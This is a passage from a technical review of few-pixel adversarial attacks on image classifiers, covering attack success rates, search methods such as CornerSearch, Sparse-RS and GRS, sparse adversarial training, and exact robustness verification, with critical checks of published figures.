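Other works quote different success rates for this attack, partly because Su and colleagues revised their paper several times. An early survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), says the attack succeeded on 70.97% of pictures, with an average confidence of 97.47% in the wrong label. By February 2018, Su and colleagues' paper gave a success rate of 68.36% and an average confidence of 73.22%. In that version the search stopped as soon as confidence in the target label passed 50%, which lowers the average, so the fall in confidence doesn't mean that the attack had become weaker.

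The 68.36% figure is the plain average of the rates for the three networks. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) gives 71.66% instead of 72.85% for NiN, evidently from another version of the paper, which lowers the average to 67.97%. The difference between the two NiN rates is smaller than the margin of error, which is about four percentage points for a rate near 70% measured on 500 pictures.

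In February 2018, Su and colleagues reported three success rates on what they called simply the CIFAR-10 test set. The later version of their paper attributes the same rates to the Kaggle set and adds much lower rates for the original CIFAR-10 test set. Morshed and colleagues still give the success rate as up to 68% on CIFAR-10, without mentioning the Kaggle set. A reader who compares that number with a later attack's success rate on the original test set could wrongly conclude that the later attack is weaker.

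In February 2018, Su and colleagues reported that a one-pixel attack on AlexNet succeeded on 41.22% of 600 ImageNet validation pictures. The average confidence in the wrong label was 5.52%. They attribute this low confidence to the attack's fitness function, which rewards lowering confidence in the correct label but not raising it for any particular wrong one. AlexNet's accuracy on unaltered pictures was 57.26%, so it mislabelled almost 43% before any attack. If the 600 pictures included those it already got wrong, ordinary mistakes could account for the whole result.

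### ImageNet and a sample of 150

The later headline success rate for AlexNet on ImageNet is 16.04%, or about 24 of 150 pictures, with an average confidence of 22.91%. If the 150 pictures are a random sample, the true rate for this attack on AlexNet probably lies between 11% and 23% (the 95% confidence interval). These results show that changing one pixel sometimes fools a network on pictures of this size, though this search does not fool AlexNet on most of them. The sample is too small to establish that AlexNet on ImageNet is harder to fool than AllConv on the original CIFAR-10 pictures, where the rate was 22.60%.

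A better search might also find more successes. Su and colleagues kept the same number of candidates and generations as for CIFAR-10, although these pictures have about 50 times as many pixels. The 400 random starting positions cover about a third of the pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture but less than 1% of those in a 227×227 picture. Later generations can move to new positions, but they start from a much thinner sample of the picture. The 16% therefore estimates how often this search succeeds with a limited number of queries, and the share of pictures with at least one pixel that could change the classification may be considerably higher.

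The thinner search may also account for part of the drop from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. To separate its effect from that of image size, a researcher would have to increase the number of candidates along with the number of pixels, or test the same photographs on the same network design at several sizes.

### How one pixel affects the whole network

Vargas and Su traced the effect of a changed pixel through a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responds at each position. Vargas and Su ran the original and altered pictures through the network and subtracted one set of feature maps from the other, layer by layer. At each position, they took either the largest or the average difference across all filters. They call the result a propagation map.

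In a successful attack, the difference between the feature maps of the original and altered images began as a small spot and spread through the layers. By the last layer, it strongly affected more than a quarter of the map. At some positions, it was nearly as large as the highest value in the original feature map.

An attack can fail even when the difference spreads. In one failed attack, on an image of a cat, the difference had almost disappeared by the last layer. But in another, on a horse, it spread at least as strongly as in the successful attack, and the network's confidence in "horse" fell from 99% to 52%, nearly enough to change the classification. In a third, on an airplane, it also spread strongly, but confidence fell only from 100% to 99%.

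Vargas and Su then averaged the maps over 1,000 attacks, of which 318 succeeded. Successful attacks tended to change pixels nearer the centre of the picture, where CIFAR-10 objects usually are. Otherwise the successes and failures looked much alike, and the average size of the difference in each layer did not distinguish them. This fits the linear account, in which the effect of a change depends on its direction as well as its size. A large change in the last layer may shift the scores of several classes together without changing their order.

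They also tested how much the exact position of the changed pixel matters. They collected every successful one-pixel attack from 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, 2,934 on LeNet, a small early network, and 1,638 on ResNet. They then made the same change at a different pixel of the same picture, without searching for a new attack.

| Where the change goes | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| A random pixel anywhere in the picture | 4.9% | 3.1% |
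| A random pixel among the eight neighbours | 33.1% | 31.3% |

A change that works at one pixel also works at a neighbouring pixel about a third of the time, seven to ten times as often as at a random pixel. Vargas and Su attribute this to the overlap between filter positions. A 3×3 filter covers each pixel from nine positions as it slides across the picture, and six of those also cover the pixel next to it. The two pixels therefore feed into many of the same calculations, although with different weights. Vargas and Su conclude that the weak point is a small region of the picture rather than a single pixel. The exact pixel still matters, though, since about two thirds of the moves to a neighbour failed.

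The test also suggests that an attacker may have to be precise to the pixel. A slightly different crop, or anything else that shifts the altered picture by one pixel relative to the network's input, could undo many of these attacks, although it would also move the rest of the picture.

### A breast-cancer classifier

Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues (2020), in *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer*, attacked a published breast-cancer detection network from IBM. The network looks for dividing cells, called mitoses, in microscope images of breast tumours. Pathologists count mitoses to judge how fast a tumour is growing. The network takes a 64×64-pixel tile, cut from a much larger image of a tissue slide, and returns a score between 0 (normal) and 1 (mitosis). The attackers sent tiles to the network and saw only this score.

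The attack used a version of differential evolution with 200 candidates, in which each child starts from the best candidate so far instead of a random one. It was limited to clear cases, meaning mitosis tiles with a score of at least 0.9 and normal tiles with a score of at most 0.1. That left 5,343 mitosis tiles and 80,725 normal tiles.

Korpihalkola and colleagues report that 91% of their attacks on mitosis tiles brought the score below 0.5, and 24% brought it below 0.05. These percentages exclude 1,594 tiles on which the search stopped immediately because none of its starting candidates had much effect. They regard such attacks as failures, and lowering the threshold that stopped the search did not help. The 3,407 successes are 91% of the remaining 3,749 tiles, but 64% of all the mitosis tiles attacked.

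In the other direction, the success rate depends heavily on the denominator. The search stopped immediately on 80,520 of the 80,725 normal tiles. Korpihalkola and colleagues report that 173 of the other 205, or 84%, rose above 0.5. Those 173 are 0.2% of all the normal tiles. Even the 173 is doubtful, because the same paper gives a median score of 0.31 after these attacks. If 84% of the scores had been above 0.5, the median would have been too.

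Changing one pixel could therefore often make this network miss a mitosis, but could almost never make it detect one that wasn't there. Korpihalkola and colleagues suggest that the network has learned to associate mitosis with large dark blobs, which a single pixel can't imitate. Missing a dividing cell is arguably the more serious error, since it makes a tumour look less active than it is. But their experiment changed the labels of single tiles, and a slide contains many tiles. If the diagnosis depends on a count of mitoses, an attacker would have to change one pixel in each of many tiles to lower the count substantially.

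Their record of colours is the most direct evidence that successful one-pixel attacks use extreme pixel values. In the attacks on mitosis tiles, the changed pixel was pure yellow, (255, 255, 0), 2,214 times, pure white 122 times, and yellow with slightly more blue in the rest. In the attacks on normal tiles, the most common colours were yellow, white and black. All three are among the eight extreme colours that the linear account predicts. An attacker who tried only those eight would probably have found most of the same successful attacks on this network.

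Morshed and colleagues summarise another test on medical pictures, which used reduced versions of standard datasets. Greyscale pictures resisted one-pixel attacks better than colour pictures did. One possible reason, based on the linear account, is that a colour pixel gives the attacker three values to push to an end of the range instead of one. But colour and greyscale medical pictures usually show different things, such as stained tissue and X-rays, so the number of channels may not be the cause.

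### Newer networks

Nearly all this evidence comes from convolutional networks designed between the late 1990s and the mid-2010s. The review by Morshed and colleagues, which covers 32 studies, found virtually no standardised measurements of one-pixel attacks on four newer kinds of network:

- Vision transformers cut a picture into square patches and let each patch influence every other.
- Swin transformers do the same within windows that shift from layer to layer.
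- Masked autoencoders learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures.
- The image encoders of multimodal models such as CLIP learn to match pictures with text.

Morshed and colleagues warn against treating this gap as evidence that newer networks are more or less robust. The studies they reviewed also rely heavily on small images, such as those in MNIST and CIFAR-10. The reviewers rated only four of the 32 studies as using highly varied data, and found complete code for only two.

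The review may not include every test on newer networks, so it is weaker evidence that a test has never been done than of what researchers usually test. Its search ended in February 2026 and required the phrase "one-pixel attack" or "single-pixel attack", so it could miss a study that reports one-pixel results as part of a test of larger budgets. Morshed and colleagues also could not obtain 25 of the 73 papers that passed their first screening, about a third. Their account of the search has another problem, because they report removing 3,647 duplicates from 3,929 records, although two of their three databases contributed only 816 records between them. Most of the duplicates would have to be repeats within the third database, Google Scholar.

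Much of the later work covered by the review makes the search more efficient. One method, OPPSLA, automatically writes small programs that decide which pixel to try next, and needs about a third as many queries as differential evolution. Another, RISOPA, combines evolutionary search with gradient information and runs up to 57 times faster, but needs partial access to the model. Morshed and colleagues caution that these studies used different networks, datasets and rules for counting successes, so the success rates do not show which method is best. More efficient searches would still make it more practical to attack large pictures thoroughly, which Su and colleagues did not do on ImageNet.

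The design of a vision transformer gives reasons to expect either result. A common version divides a 224×224 picture into patches of 16×16 pixels and first computes weighted sums of the 768 channel values in each patch. One pixel supplies only three of those values, so it should have little influence if the weights are fairly even. If a few weights are much larger than the rest, a pixel they apply to could have a lot of influence, as in the linear example with ten heavy pixels. Any effect that remains can reach every other patch in the next layer, whereas in a convolutional network it spreads outwards gradually.

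Differences in accuracy also complicate the comparison. The CIFAR-10 networks that Su and colleagues attacked were right on 85 to 88% of the Kaggle pictures, while the best current networks exceed 99% on the original test set. A more accurate network may have a wider margin between the correct label and the next one, but high accuracy on ordinary pictures has often come with poor robustness to other adversarial attacks. A fair test would run the same search with the same number of queries on a transformer and a convolutional network of similar accuracy, at the same picture size, and count only pictures that both label correctly.

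## Experiments that change a handful of pixels

Changing one pixel fooled the networks that Su and colleagues tested on 23 to 35% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. Attackers who can change several pixels succeed much more often. Some researchers look for the fewest pixels they must change to alter the network's label for each picture. Others allow changes to at most k pixels and report the network's robust accuracy, which is the share of pictures it still classifies correctly under attack.

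Suppose that fooling a classifier on five pictures requires changing at least 1, 2, 2, 7 and 40 pixels, respectively. The median is 2, but an attack limited to five pixels fails on two of the pictures. A search can miss a smaller change that works, so the measured median and number of failures are upper bounds.

It also matters whether a paper counts pixels or single channel values. An attacker limited to 20 pixels can change up to 60 channel values, while 20 channel values may lie in as few as seven pixels.

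### The fewest pixels that change a label

Researchers had five main methods by 2019:

- JSMA, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack, uses gradients to estimate how each input value affects the class scores. It changes the most influential values, a few at a time, until the label changes.
- The L0 attack of Carlini and Wagner starts with a small change spread over the whole picture. It restores the pixels that contribute least, attacks again with the rest, and repeats this until the attack fails.
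- LocSearchAdv, the local search of Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, tests changes to a set of pixels, keeps those that hurt the correct label most, and looks near them for the next ones.
- SparseFool, described earlier, uses a linear approximation of the network and minimises the sum of the amplitudes.
- The Pointwise attack starts with a picture so noisy that the network already mislabels it, then restores pixels for as long as the label stays wrong.

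*Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* added CornerSearch, a black-box method that needs the class scores. It gets its name from the eight extreme colours, which are the corners of the cube of all colours. On a CIFAR-10 picture it works like this:

1. Set each pixel in turn to each of the eight extreme colours. If any of these changes gives a wrong label, stop.
2. For each wrong label, rank the one-pixel changes by how close they bring its score to that of the correct label. Make one more ranking for the best wrong label of any kind. Keep the top 100 changes in each.
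3. Draw two changes at random from a ranking, apply both to the original picture and check the label. Do this 1,000 times for every ranking.
4. If nothing has worked, draw three changes at a time, then four, and so on up to 50.

Higher-ranked changes are more likely to be drawn. The change ranked i out of N has a probability of (2N − 2i + 1)/N², so with N = 100 the best change has a 1.99% chance on each draw and the worst 0.01%. Each combination starts from the original picture, which avoids the weakness of a greedy search. This method takes up to 10,000 queries for every number of pixels tried, or almost 500,000 for a picture on which every attempt fails.

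The table shows the 2019 comparison on CIFAR-10, with all counts in pixels. The network was a version of Network in Network, one of the designs that Su and colleagues attacked.

| Attack | Access | Success rate | Mean pixels | Median pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | White-box | 100% | 54.5 | 47 |
| LocSearchAdv | Black-box | 97.3% | 38.4 | Not reported |
| Carlini and Wagner | White-box | 100% | 16.6 | 11 |
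| SparseFool | White-box | 100% | 16.1 | 12 |
| Pointwise | Black-box | 100% | 4.6 | 3 |
| CornerSearch | Black-box | 99.6% | 2.8 | 2 |

The LocSearchAdv figures come from that method's own paper and a different trained network, so they are only roughly comparable. The median of 2 fits the earlier one-pixel results, in which Su and colleagues fooled their copy of this design on 35% of the original test pictures. A second pixel seems to bring the share above half. A pixel count means little without the name of the attack that produced it, since the JSMA result of 47 alone would make this network seem more than twenty times as hard to fool as it was.

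CornerSearch needed many more pixels on a reduced version of ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet version had nine broad classes and pictures of 50,176 pixels. CornerSearch fooled a ResNet-50 on 83 of 89 pictures, changing a median of 50 pixels. SparseFool fooled it on all 89, with a median of 101 pixels, and ran about 55 times faster. Fifty pixels are 0.1% of one of these pictures, while two pixels are 0.2% of a CIFAR-10 picture, so the number of changed pixels grew more slowly than the size of the picture.

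### A fixed budget and random search

In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) fixed the number of pixels to change, k, in advance. Their attacker starts by giving k random pixels random extreme colours. At every step it swaps some of these pixels for others, again with random positions and extreme colours, and queries the network once. It keeps the swap only if the gap narrows between the correct label's score and the highest score of any wrong label. The attacker swaps many pixels at once in early steps and only a few in later ones.

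Sparse-RS, a simple search, beat every other attack it was tested against. On 500 ImageNet pictures with the full 1,000 classes, it lowered robust accuracy to 1.8% for VGG-16 and 4.2% for ResNet-50, using at most 50 pixels and 10,000 queries. CornerSearch lowered robust accuracy to only 18% and 28% with 600,000 queries, and was tested on only 100 pictures. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled VGG-16 on every picture the model had labelled correctly, using a mean of 171 queries and a median of 25.

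The median attack on the nine-class version of ImageNet needed fifty pixels, while here fifty were enough for nearly every picture. The better search may explain part of the difference, and the larger number of classes may explain another part. With 1,000 classes, the attacker can often succeed by getting the classifier to choose a label closely related to the correct one. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) prints examples in which a cock is classified as a hen and a lorikeet as a macaw. These changes would not count as successes if one broad class covered all birds.

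Croce and colleagues use a linear classifier whose inputs are all 0 or 1 to explain why the attack needs so few queries. To find the 50 most damaging of 150,528 inputs, an attacker who doesn't know the weights needs about one query for nearly every input. But the attacker rarely needs those exact 50. If any 50 of the 5,050 most damaging inputs will do, they prove that fewer than 8,900 queries are enough on average.

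### Using the gradient as well

The obvious white-box attack does worse than Sparse-RS, which guesses, even though it can use the model's gradients. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* introduced this attack, PGD₀, which repeatedly moves the whole picture in the direction of the gradient, keeps the changes to the k pixels where they matter most and restores the other pixels. In the ImageNet test with 50 pixels, it left 13.0% of pictures correctly labelled by VGG-16 and 18.8% by ResNet-50, far more than Sparse-RS did.

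Zhong and Liu's sparse projected gradient descent (sPGD) chooses pixels and colours separately. A list of chosen pixels has no gradient, because a pixel is either on it or not. sPGD therefore gives every pixel a continuous score, adjusts the scores with the gradient and changes the k pixels with the highest scores. It adjusts the colours in steps of fixed size. One version updates only the colours of the currently chosen pixels, which refines the current attack. Another updates the colours of all pixels, so that a pixel chosen later already has a damaging colour. If the attack is failing and the chosen pixels have not changed for three steps, sPGD resets the scores to random values.

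Neither version was best on every network, and Sparse-RS beat both on some. Zhong and Liu therefore combined all three in sparse-AutoAttack (sAA), which counts a picture as broken if any of them succeeds. Each attack runs for up to 10,000 steps. Computing a gradient takes about as long as two ordinary passes through the network, so testing a picture that withstands all three attacks takes the equivalent of 70,000 passes.

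Using sAA, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at several budgets, all in pixels:

| Network | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.7% | 0.1% | – | – | – |
| Trained against small L∞ changes | 44.3% | 23.6% | 10.8% | 6.3% | 0.7% |
| Trained against small L2 changes | 59.7% | 31.3% | 13.2% | 4.7% | 0.0% |
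| Trained against few-pixel changes | 72.9% | 59.2% | 47.2% | 35.2% | 19.5% |

Changing three pixels cut the ordinary network's accuracy to 20.6%, and changing ten, about 1% of the picture, cut it to almost zero. Training a network to resist faint changes across the whole picture helped considerably against five-pixel attacks but hardly at all against attacks on 20 or 30 pixels. Kotyan and Vargas found little benefit from such training, but they used a different search method and different networks.

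### Counting channel values instead

σ-zero, the attack of Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2025), in *σ-zero*, looks for the smallest number of changed channel values, of which a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072. The L0 count is useless to a gradient method because it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as a value changes at all. σ-zero replaces it with a smooth sum over all the changes xᵢ:

x₁²/(x₁² + σ) + x₂²/(x₂² + σ) + …

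With values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to the sum, a change of 0.1 adds 0.91 and a change of 0.01 adds 0.09. So the sum is close to the true count when changes are large, but it has a slope that the attack can follow to shrink the small ones. After each step, the attack also cancels every change below a threshold, which it raises while the network's label is wrong and lowers when the correct label returns.

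On a standard ResNet-18 for ImageNet, the σ-zero attack needed to change a median of five of the 150,528 channel values, which lie in at most five pixels. On four CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist other attacks, the medians ranged from 11 to 32 values. These medians are somewhat low because Cinà and colleagues count pictures that the network already mislabelled as needing zero changes. Each attack took 1,000 steps, or 2,000 queries if a gradient counts as one query.

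The next table gives robust accuracy under Sparse-RS, which Croce and colleagues ran in both ways with the same k.

| Network | k | Counting pixels | Counting channel values |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 50 | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 50 | 4.2% | 11.2% |
| ResNet-18 trained against L2 changes, CIFAR-10 | 24 | 14.3% | 36.6% |
| ResNet-18 trained against L1 changes, CIFAR-10 | 24 | 19.0% | 61.7% |

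L1 here means a limit on the sum of the amplitudes. The last network looks more than three times as robust when k counts channel values, but only because the attacker can change at most a third as many values.

Whether changes are counted in channel values or in pixels also affects which attack looks best. Cinà and colleagues found that, with a budget of 100 channel values on ImageNet, σ-zero fooled four networks more often than the better of sPGD and Sparse-RS, by 4 to 12 percentage points. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested σ-zero with a budget of k = 20 pixels on nine CIFAR-10 networks trained against small changes. There, σ-zero left 19 to 37% of pictures correctly labelled, while sAA left 5 to 14%. σ-zero was at a disadvantage in this test because it gains nothing by putting its changes in the same pixel. In *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial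 Attacks*, Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) also found that attacks that minimise channel values and attacks that minimise pixels each did better on the count they minimise.

### Training a network to resist

Adversarial training needs newly attacked pictures at every step, so the attack has to be fast. Sparse-RS is unsuitable because it achieves little in a few steps. Zhong and Liu instead used 20 steps of sPGD. They call the plain version of this training sAT. A second version, sTRADES, also rewards accuracy on the original picture and similar outputs for the original and altered pictures. They trained both networks with a budget of 120 pixels, six times the budget used in testing.

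The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with k = 20 counted in pixels. The sPGD column shows the stronger of its two versions.

| Training | Unaltered | PGD₀ | sPGD | Sparse-RS | sAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against PGD₀, plain | 77.5% | 56.0% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Against PGD₀, TRADES | 90.0% | 61.1% | 27.3% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| sAT | 84.5% | 78.0% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
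| sTRADES | 89.8% | 86.1% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

Networks trained against PGD₀ became robust mostly to PGD₀ itself. In 2019, *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* reported 46% robust accuracy for such a network against CornerSearch at ten pixels. Zhong and Liu later trained new networks with the same settings. At 20 pixels, the robust accuracy of these networks was 56 to 61% against PGD₀ but less than 5% against sAA.

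sTRADES gives a much larger gain, and it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by about four points, while sAT lowered it by about nine. This loss may not be inevitable. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the sAT network classified 86.2% of unaltered pictures correctly and the ordinary network 83.0%, although with 500 test pictures the difference could be due to chance. On traffic signs, the two were almost equal, at 99.8% and 99.9%.

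Training in this way took more than five hours on CIFAR-10. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, tried to shorten it by using one attack step instead of 20. With plain sAT, the network learned to recognise the one-step attack itself. It labelled 90.4% of pictures correctly after that attack, compared with 77.5% without any attack, but its robust accuracy under sAA was zero.

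To find out why, Zhong and colleagues tested whether the network was vulnerable to weaker changes at the same pixels. They gradually reduced the strength of the one-step changes, but accuracy never fell below 69%. The successful sAA changes were mostly at other pixels, so they concluded that one-step training had prepared the network for changes at the wrong pixels.

The choice of which pixels to change also makes training unstable. After a tiny update of the weights, the most damaging pixels may be entirely different. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, two perturbations of 120 pixels each can be as much as 26.8 apart in L2 distance, compared with at most 1.0 for two perturbations within the usual L2 limit for CIFAR-10. The direction of the weight updates can therefore change abruptly from one step to the next.

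Zhong and colleagues smoothed these jumps by using less categorical labels, based on the network's own earlier predictions, and by also counting the error on unaltered pictures during training. They also added random noise to the training pictures. With these changes, one-step training took 50 minutes and reached 63.0% robust accuracy at 20 pixels and 82.5% accuracy on unaltered pictures. With the same changes, 20-step sTRADES reached 65.5% and 82.2%, which is about four points higher than the original sTRADES under attack but almost eight points lower on unaltered pictures.

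### Why gradients can miss what random search finds

On the sTRADES network, sPGD left 81.7% of pictures correctly labelled despite having full access to the weights, while Sparse-RS left 61.8% using only the network's output scores. An even wider gap between attacks appeared in 2019 on an MNIST network trained against small L∞ changes. With a budget of 15 pixels, the network's robust accuracy was 96% under SparseFool, 60% under PGD₀ and zero under CornerSearch.

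Part of the reason is that the gradient can be misleading for changes this large. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested this by changing one more pixel in partly attacked pictures. On one ImageNet network trained to resist L∞ changes, changing any one of the most promising 0.1% of pixels should have lowered the margin by an average of 0.074, according to the gradient. Instead, the margin rose by an average of 0.020. On the sAT and sTRADES networks, the predicted effects of changing single pixels were negatively correlated with the actual effects. Those networks were trained against sPGD, and such training favors any weights that make sPGD fail, including weights that only make its gradient misleading, which is known as gradient masking.

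Unlike sPGD, random search keeps a change only if it actually narrows the margin. In a simplified model, suppose that 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful and that an attack succeeds once ten of its 20 chosen pixels are among them. If the gradient gives no useful information, an attack that accepts every change finds such a set at most about once in 70 million steps. An attack that swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps.

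Zhong and Liu blame gradient masking on the restriction to k pixels, which often forces the attack away from the direction of the gradient. The 2026 experiments point more to the rule for accepting moves. Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), the attack proposed there, uses the gradient for suggestions only:

1. Start with k random pixels, as in Sparse-RS, and compute the gradient.
2. Estimate how much each unused pixel would help and how much each chosen one contributes. Draw pixels to add and to drop at random, with better odds for the better candidates.
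3. Give each new pixel the extreme colour that the gradient favours.
4. Query the network, and keep the swap only if the margin narrows.
5. Until a swap succeeds, do not try the same pixels again unless too few others are left.

The temperature, T, controls how closely the random draws follow the ranking. The odds of drawing a pixel are proportional to e^(z/T), where z is the number of standard deviations by which its estimate exceeds the average. A pixel with z = 4 is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one when T = 4, the setting for additions, and 55 times as likely when T = 1, the setting for removals. Removals follow the ranking more closely because their estimates are more reliable. On the ImageNet networks, the gradient ranked the pixels already chosen fairly well but ranked new ones poorly.

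The table shows robust accuracy, with k counted in pixels, after 10,000 steps.

| Network | k | Better sPGD version | Sparse-RS | sAA | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| sAT, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 75.0% | 35.2% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| sTRADES, CIFAR-10 | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
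| XCiT trained against L∞ changes, ImageNet | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

GRS uses the equivalent of 30,000 passes per surviving picture, less than half as many as sAA. It was stronger than sAA or within one point of it in 17 of 18 main tests. When GRS accepted every swap, robust accuracy on sTRADES rose from 58.0% to 87.2%, although the gradient still suggested swaps in the same way. This is good evidence that the acceptance rule is the main problem, but it doesn't explain why GRS still beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points on sTRADES, where the gradient's predictions about single pixels were worse than useless.

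XCiT is a vision transformer, a newer design that one-pixel studies have mostly neglected. Against 50-pixel attacks, its robust accuracy was 26.4%, compared with 4.0 to 7.7% for three convolutional networks also trained against L∞ changes. The σ-zero attack had to change a median of 23 channel values to fool a transformer of the same family, compared with 3 to 13 for three other ImageNet networks. Both comparisons suggest some advantage for transformers, but the networks also differed in training and in accuracy on unaltered pictures.

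### How far the robustness figures can fall

Better attacks have repeatedly lowered published figures for robust accuracy. Two MNIST classifiers that work by reconstructing each digit kept 69% and 77% robust accuracy under the Pointwise attack, with a budget of 12 pixels. Croce and colleagues lowered those figures to 45% and 49% with Sparse-RS, on 100 digits. The drop for sTRADES, from 61.3% to 58.0%, is much smaller, which might suggest that the figures for the newest defences are close to accurate.

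Zhong and Liu also attacked their networks with small square patches, choosing both the position and the colours. Two 3×3 patches reduced the robust accuracy of sTRADES to 46.7%. Zhong and Liu present this as weakness against an unfamiliar kind of change, but two patches contain at most 18 pixels, so an attacker with a budget of 20 pixels could use them. The network's robust accuracy at 20 pixels is therefore at most about 47%, well below the estimates from sAA and GRS, which choose pixels freely.

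The gap is far larger on the 100-class version of ImageNet. When sAA could change up to 200 pixels, the sAT network still classified 61.2% of images correctly. Two 10×10 patches, which also cover at most 200 pixels, reduced its accuracy to 10.0%.

Patches probably work because the networks trained on scattered pixels and learned to ignore isolated dots, and a solid block doesn't look like isolated dots. Patches also leave far fewer possibilities to search. There are about 405,000 ways to place two 3×3 patches on a 32×32 image, but about 2 × 10³⁸ ways to choose 18 separate pixels, so a search over separate pixels may never form a block even when a block would work. Tests of robustness to few-pixel attacks should therefore include both compact groups of pixels and scattered ones.

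## Proofs that no change of a few pixels alters the label

The network that withstood scattered pixels but failed against square patches shows that a failed attack proves little. An attacker who tries 10,000 combinations of pixels leaves almost all combinations untried. For a given picture and a budget of k pixels, a proof establishes that the label stays the same whichever k pixels the attacker picks, scattered or in a block, and whatever valid colours they receive. The share of pictures that the network labels correctly and that have such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

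Exact verification analyses an ordinary network without changing it. Statistical certificates instead replace the network with a classifier that labels many incomplete copies of the picture and takes a vote. This makes the guarantee much easier to calculate but lowers accuracy.

### Bounding every colour at once

A 32×32 picture contains 523,776 pairs of pixels and 178,433,024 triples. At a thousandth of a second per set, a computer would take about two days to check every triple and about 300 years to check all 9.3 trillion sets of five. Each set also allows far too many colour combinations to try, about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ for a single pair.

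Verifiers calculate how low the margin could go instead of trying colours. In the linear example with ten heavy pixels, each heavy pixel can lower the score by at most 0.2, so no nine pixels can lower it by more than 1.8. The margin is 2, so the picture is proved robust for k = 9 without searching through sets of pixels or colours.

In a deep network, the verifier encloses the output of each ReLU between two straight lines and carries these bounds forward from layer to layer. The final range contains every margin the network can produce, and usually some that it can't. If the lowest value in the range is above zero for every wrong label, the label cannot change. If it's below zero for any of them, an attack may exist, or the bounds may be too loose to rule one out.

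### Larger sets that cover all the small ones

Calzone, which Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen built in 2023, reduces the number of pixel sets to check by checking larger ones. If changing 50 pixels at once, in any way, can't alter the label, then changing any three of them can't either. One successful check of a 50-pixel set therefore covers all 19,600 sets of three pixels within it.

Every choice of k pixels must lie within at least one set, which makes the collection of sets a covering design. For example, a 3×3 picture has 36 pairs of pixels, but 12 sets of three cover them all: the three rows, the three columns and the six diagonals, if a diagonal that leaves the picture on one side re-enters on the other. Checking sets of 50 pixels instead of each of the 178 million triples in a 32×32 picture would take at least 9,104 checks, and an actual design needs more because its sets overlap.

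Larger sets mean fewer checks, but each check is more likely to fail, since more pixels may change together. Calzone handles the trade-off as follows:

1. Test random sets of different sizes to estimate how often the bounds succeed and how long each check takes.
2. Use these estimates to choose the set size with the lowest expected total time, and cover the picture with sets of that size.
3. Let all the pixels in a set take any valid value, keep the rest fixed, and bound the margin.
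4. If the bounds fail, cover that set with smaller sets and check those.
5. If a set of exactly k pixels still fails, pass it to a mixed-integer solver, a slower program that either proves the set safe or finds an attack.

The last step makes the method exact, so given enough time it can determine for every picture whether changing k pixels can alter the label. Calzone usually finished within minutes, and its hardest cases, at k = 5, finished within a few hours. The solver on its own was already too slow at k = 3.

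CoVerD, the verifier in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024), also allows sets of different sizes in the same covering. It predicts the mix of sizes in each candidate covering and picks the one it estimates will need the least computation.

Both programs do unnecessary work in step 3, because they allow all 50 pixels in a set to change when the attacker can change only k of them. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) added up only the k largest possible effects on each linear bound, which made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest tests (geometric mean 3.16).

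The same work explains why ignoring the limits on pixel values is a poor shortcut. Suppose each pixel's change is measured as a fraction of the distance to the end of its range, and these fractions can add up to at most k. If pixel values must also be valid, this describes the smallest convex shape that contains every picture the attacker can reach. Allowing invalid values hardly increases the shape's volume when there are many pixels, but it lets a single pixel move k times as far as it really can. If one pixel can lower a score by 1 and the others by 0.1 each, five pixels can lower it by 1.4, but the looser shape gives a bound of 5. In tests with k above 4, the looser shape did worse than letting every pixel in the set change.

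*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) added another way to divide the problem. It can require one particular pixel to be among the changed ones and let the other k − 1 lie anywhere. For a 28×28 picture and k = 5, this gives 784 cases, and each proof covers about 15.5 billion sets of five pixels. The bounds become tighter when the required pixel is unimportant, because it uses one of the attacker's k changes. In the linear example, five pixels can lower the score by 1.0, but only by 0.81 if one of them is a light pixel. Where the bounds are still too loose to prove a case, the program requires a second pixel, then a third. It first samples cases to estimate whether this approach or a covering design will be faster.

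### How many pictures the exact methods settle

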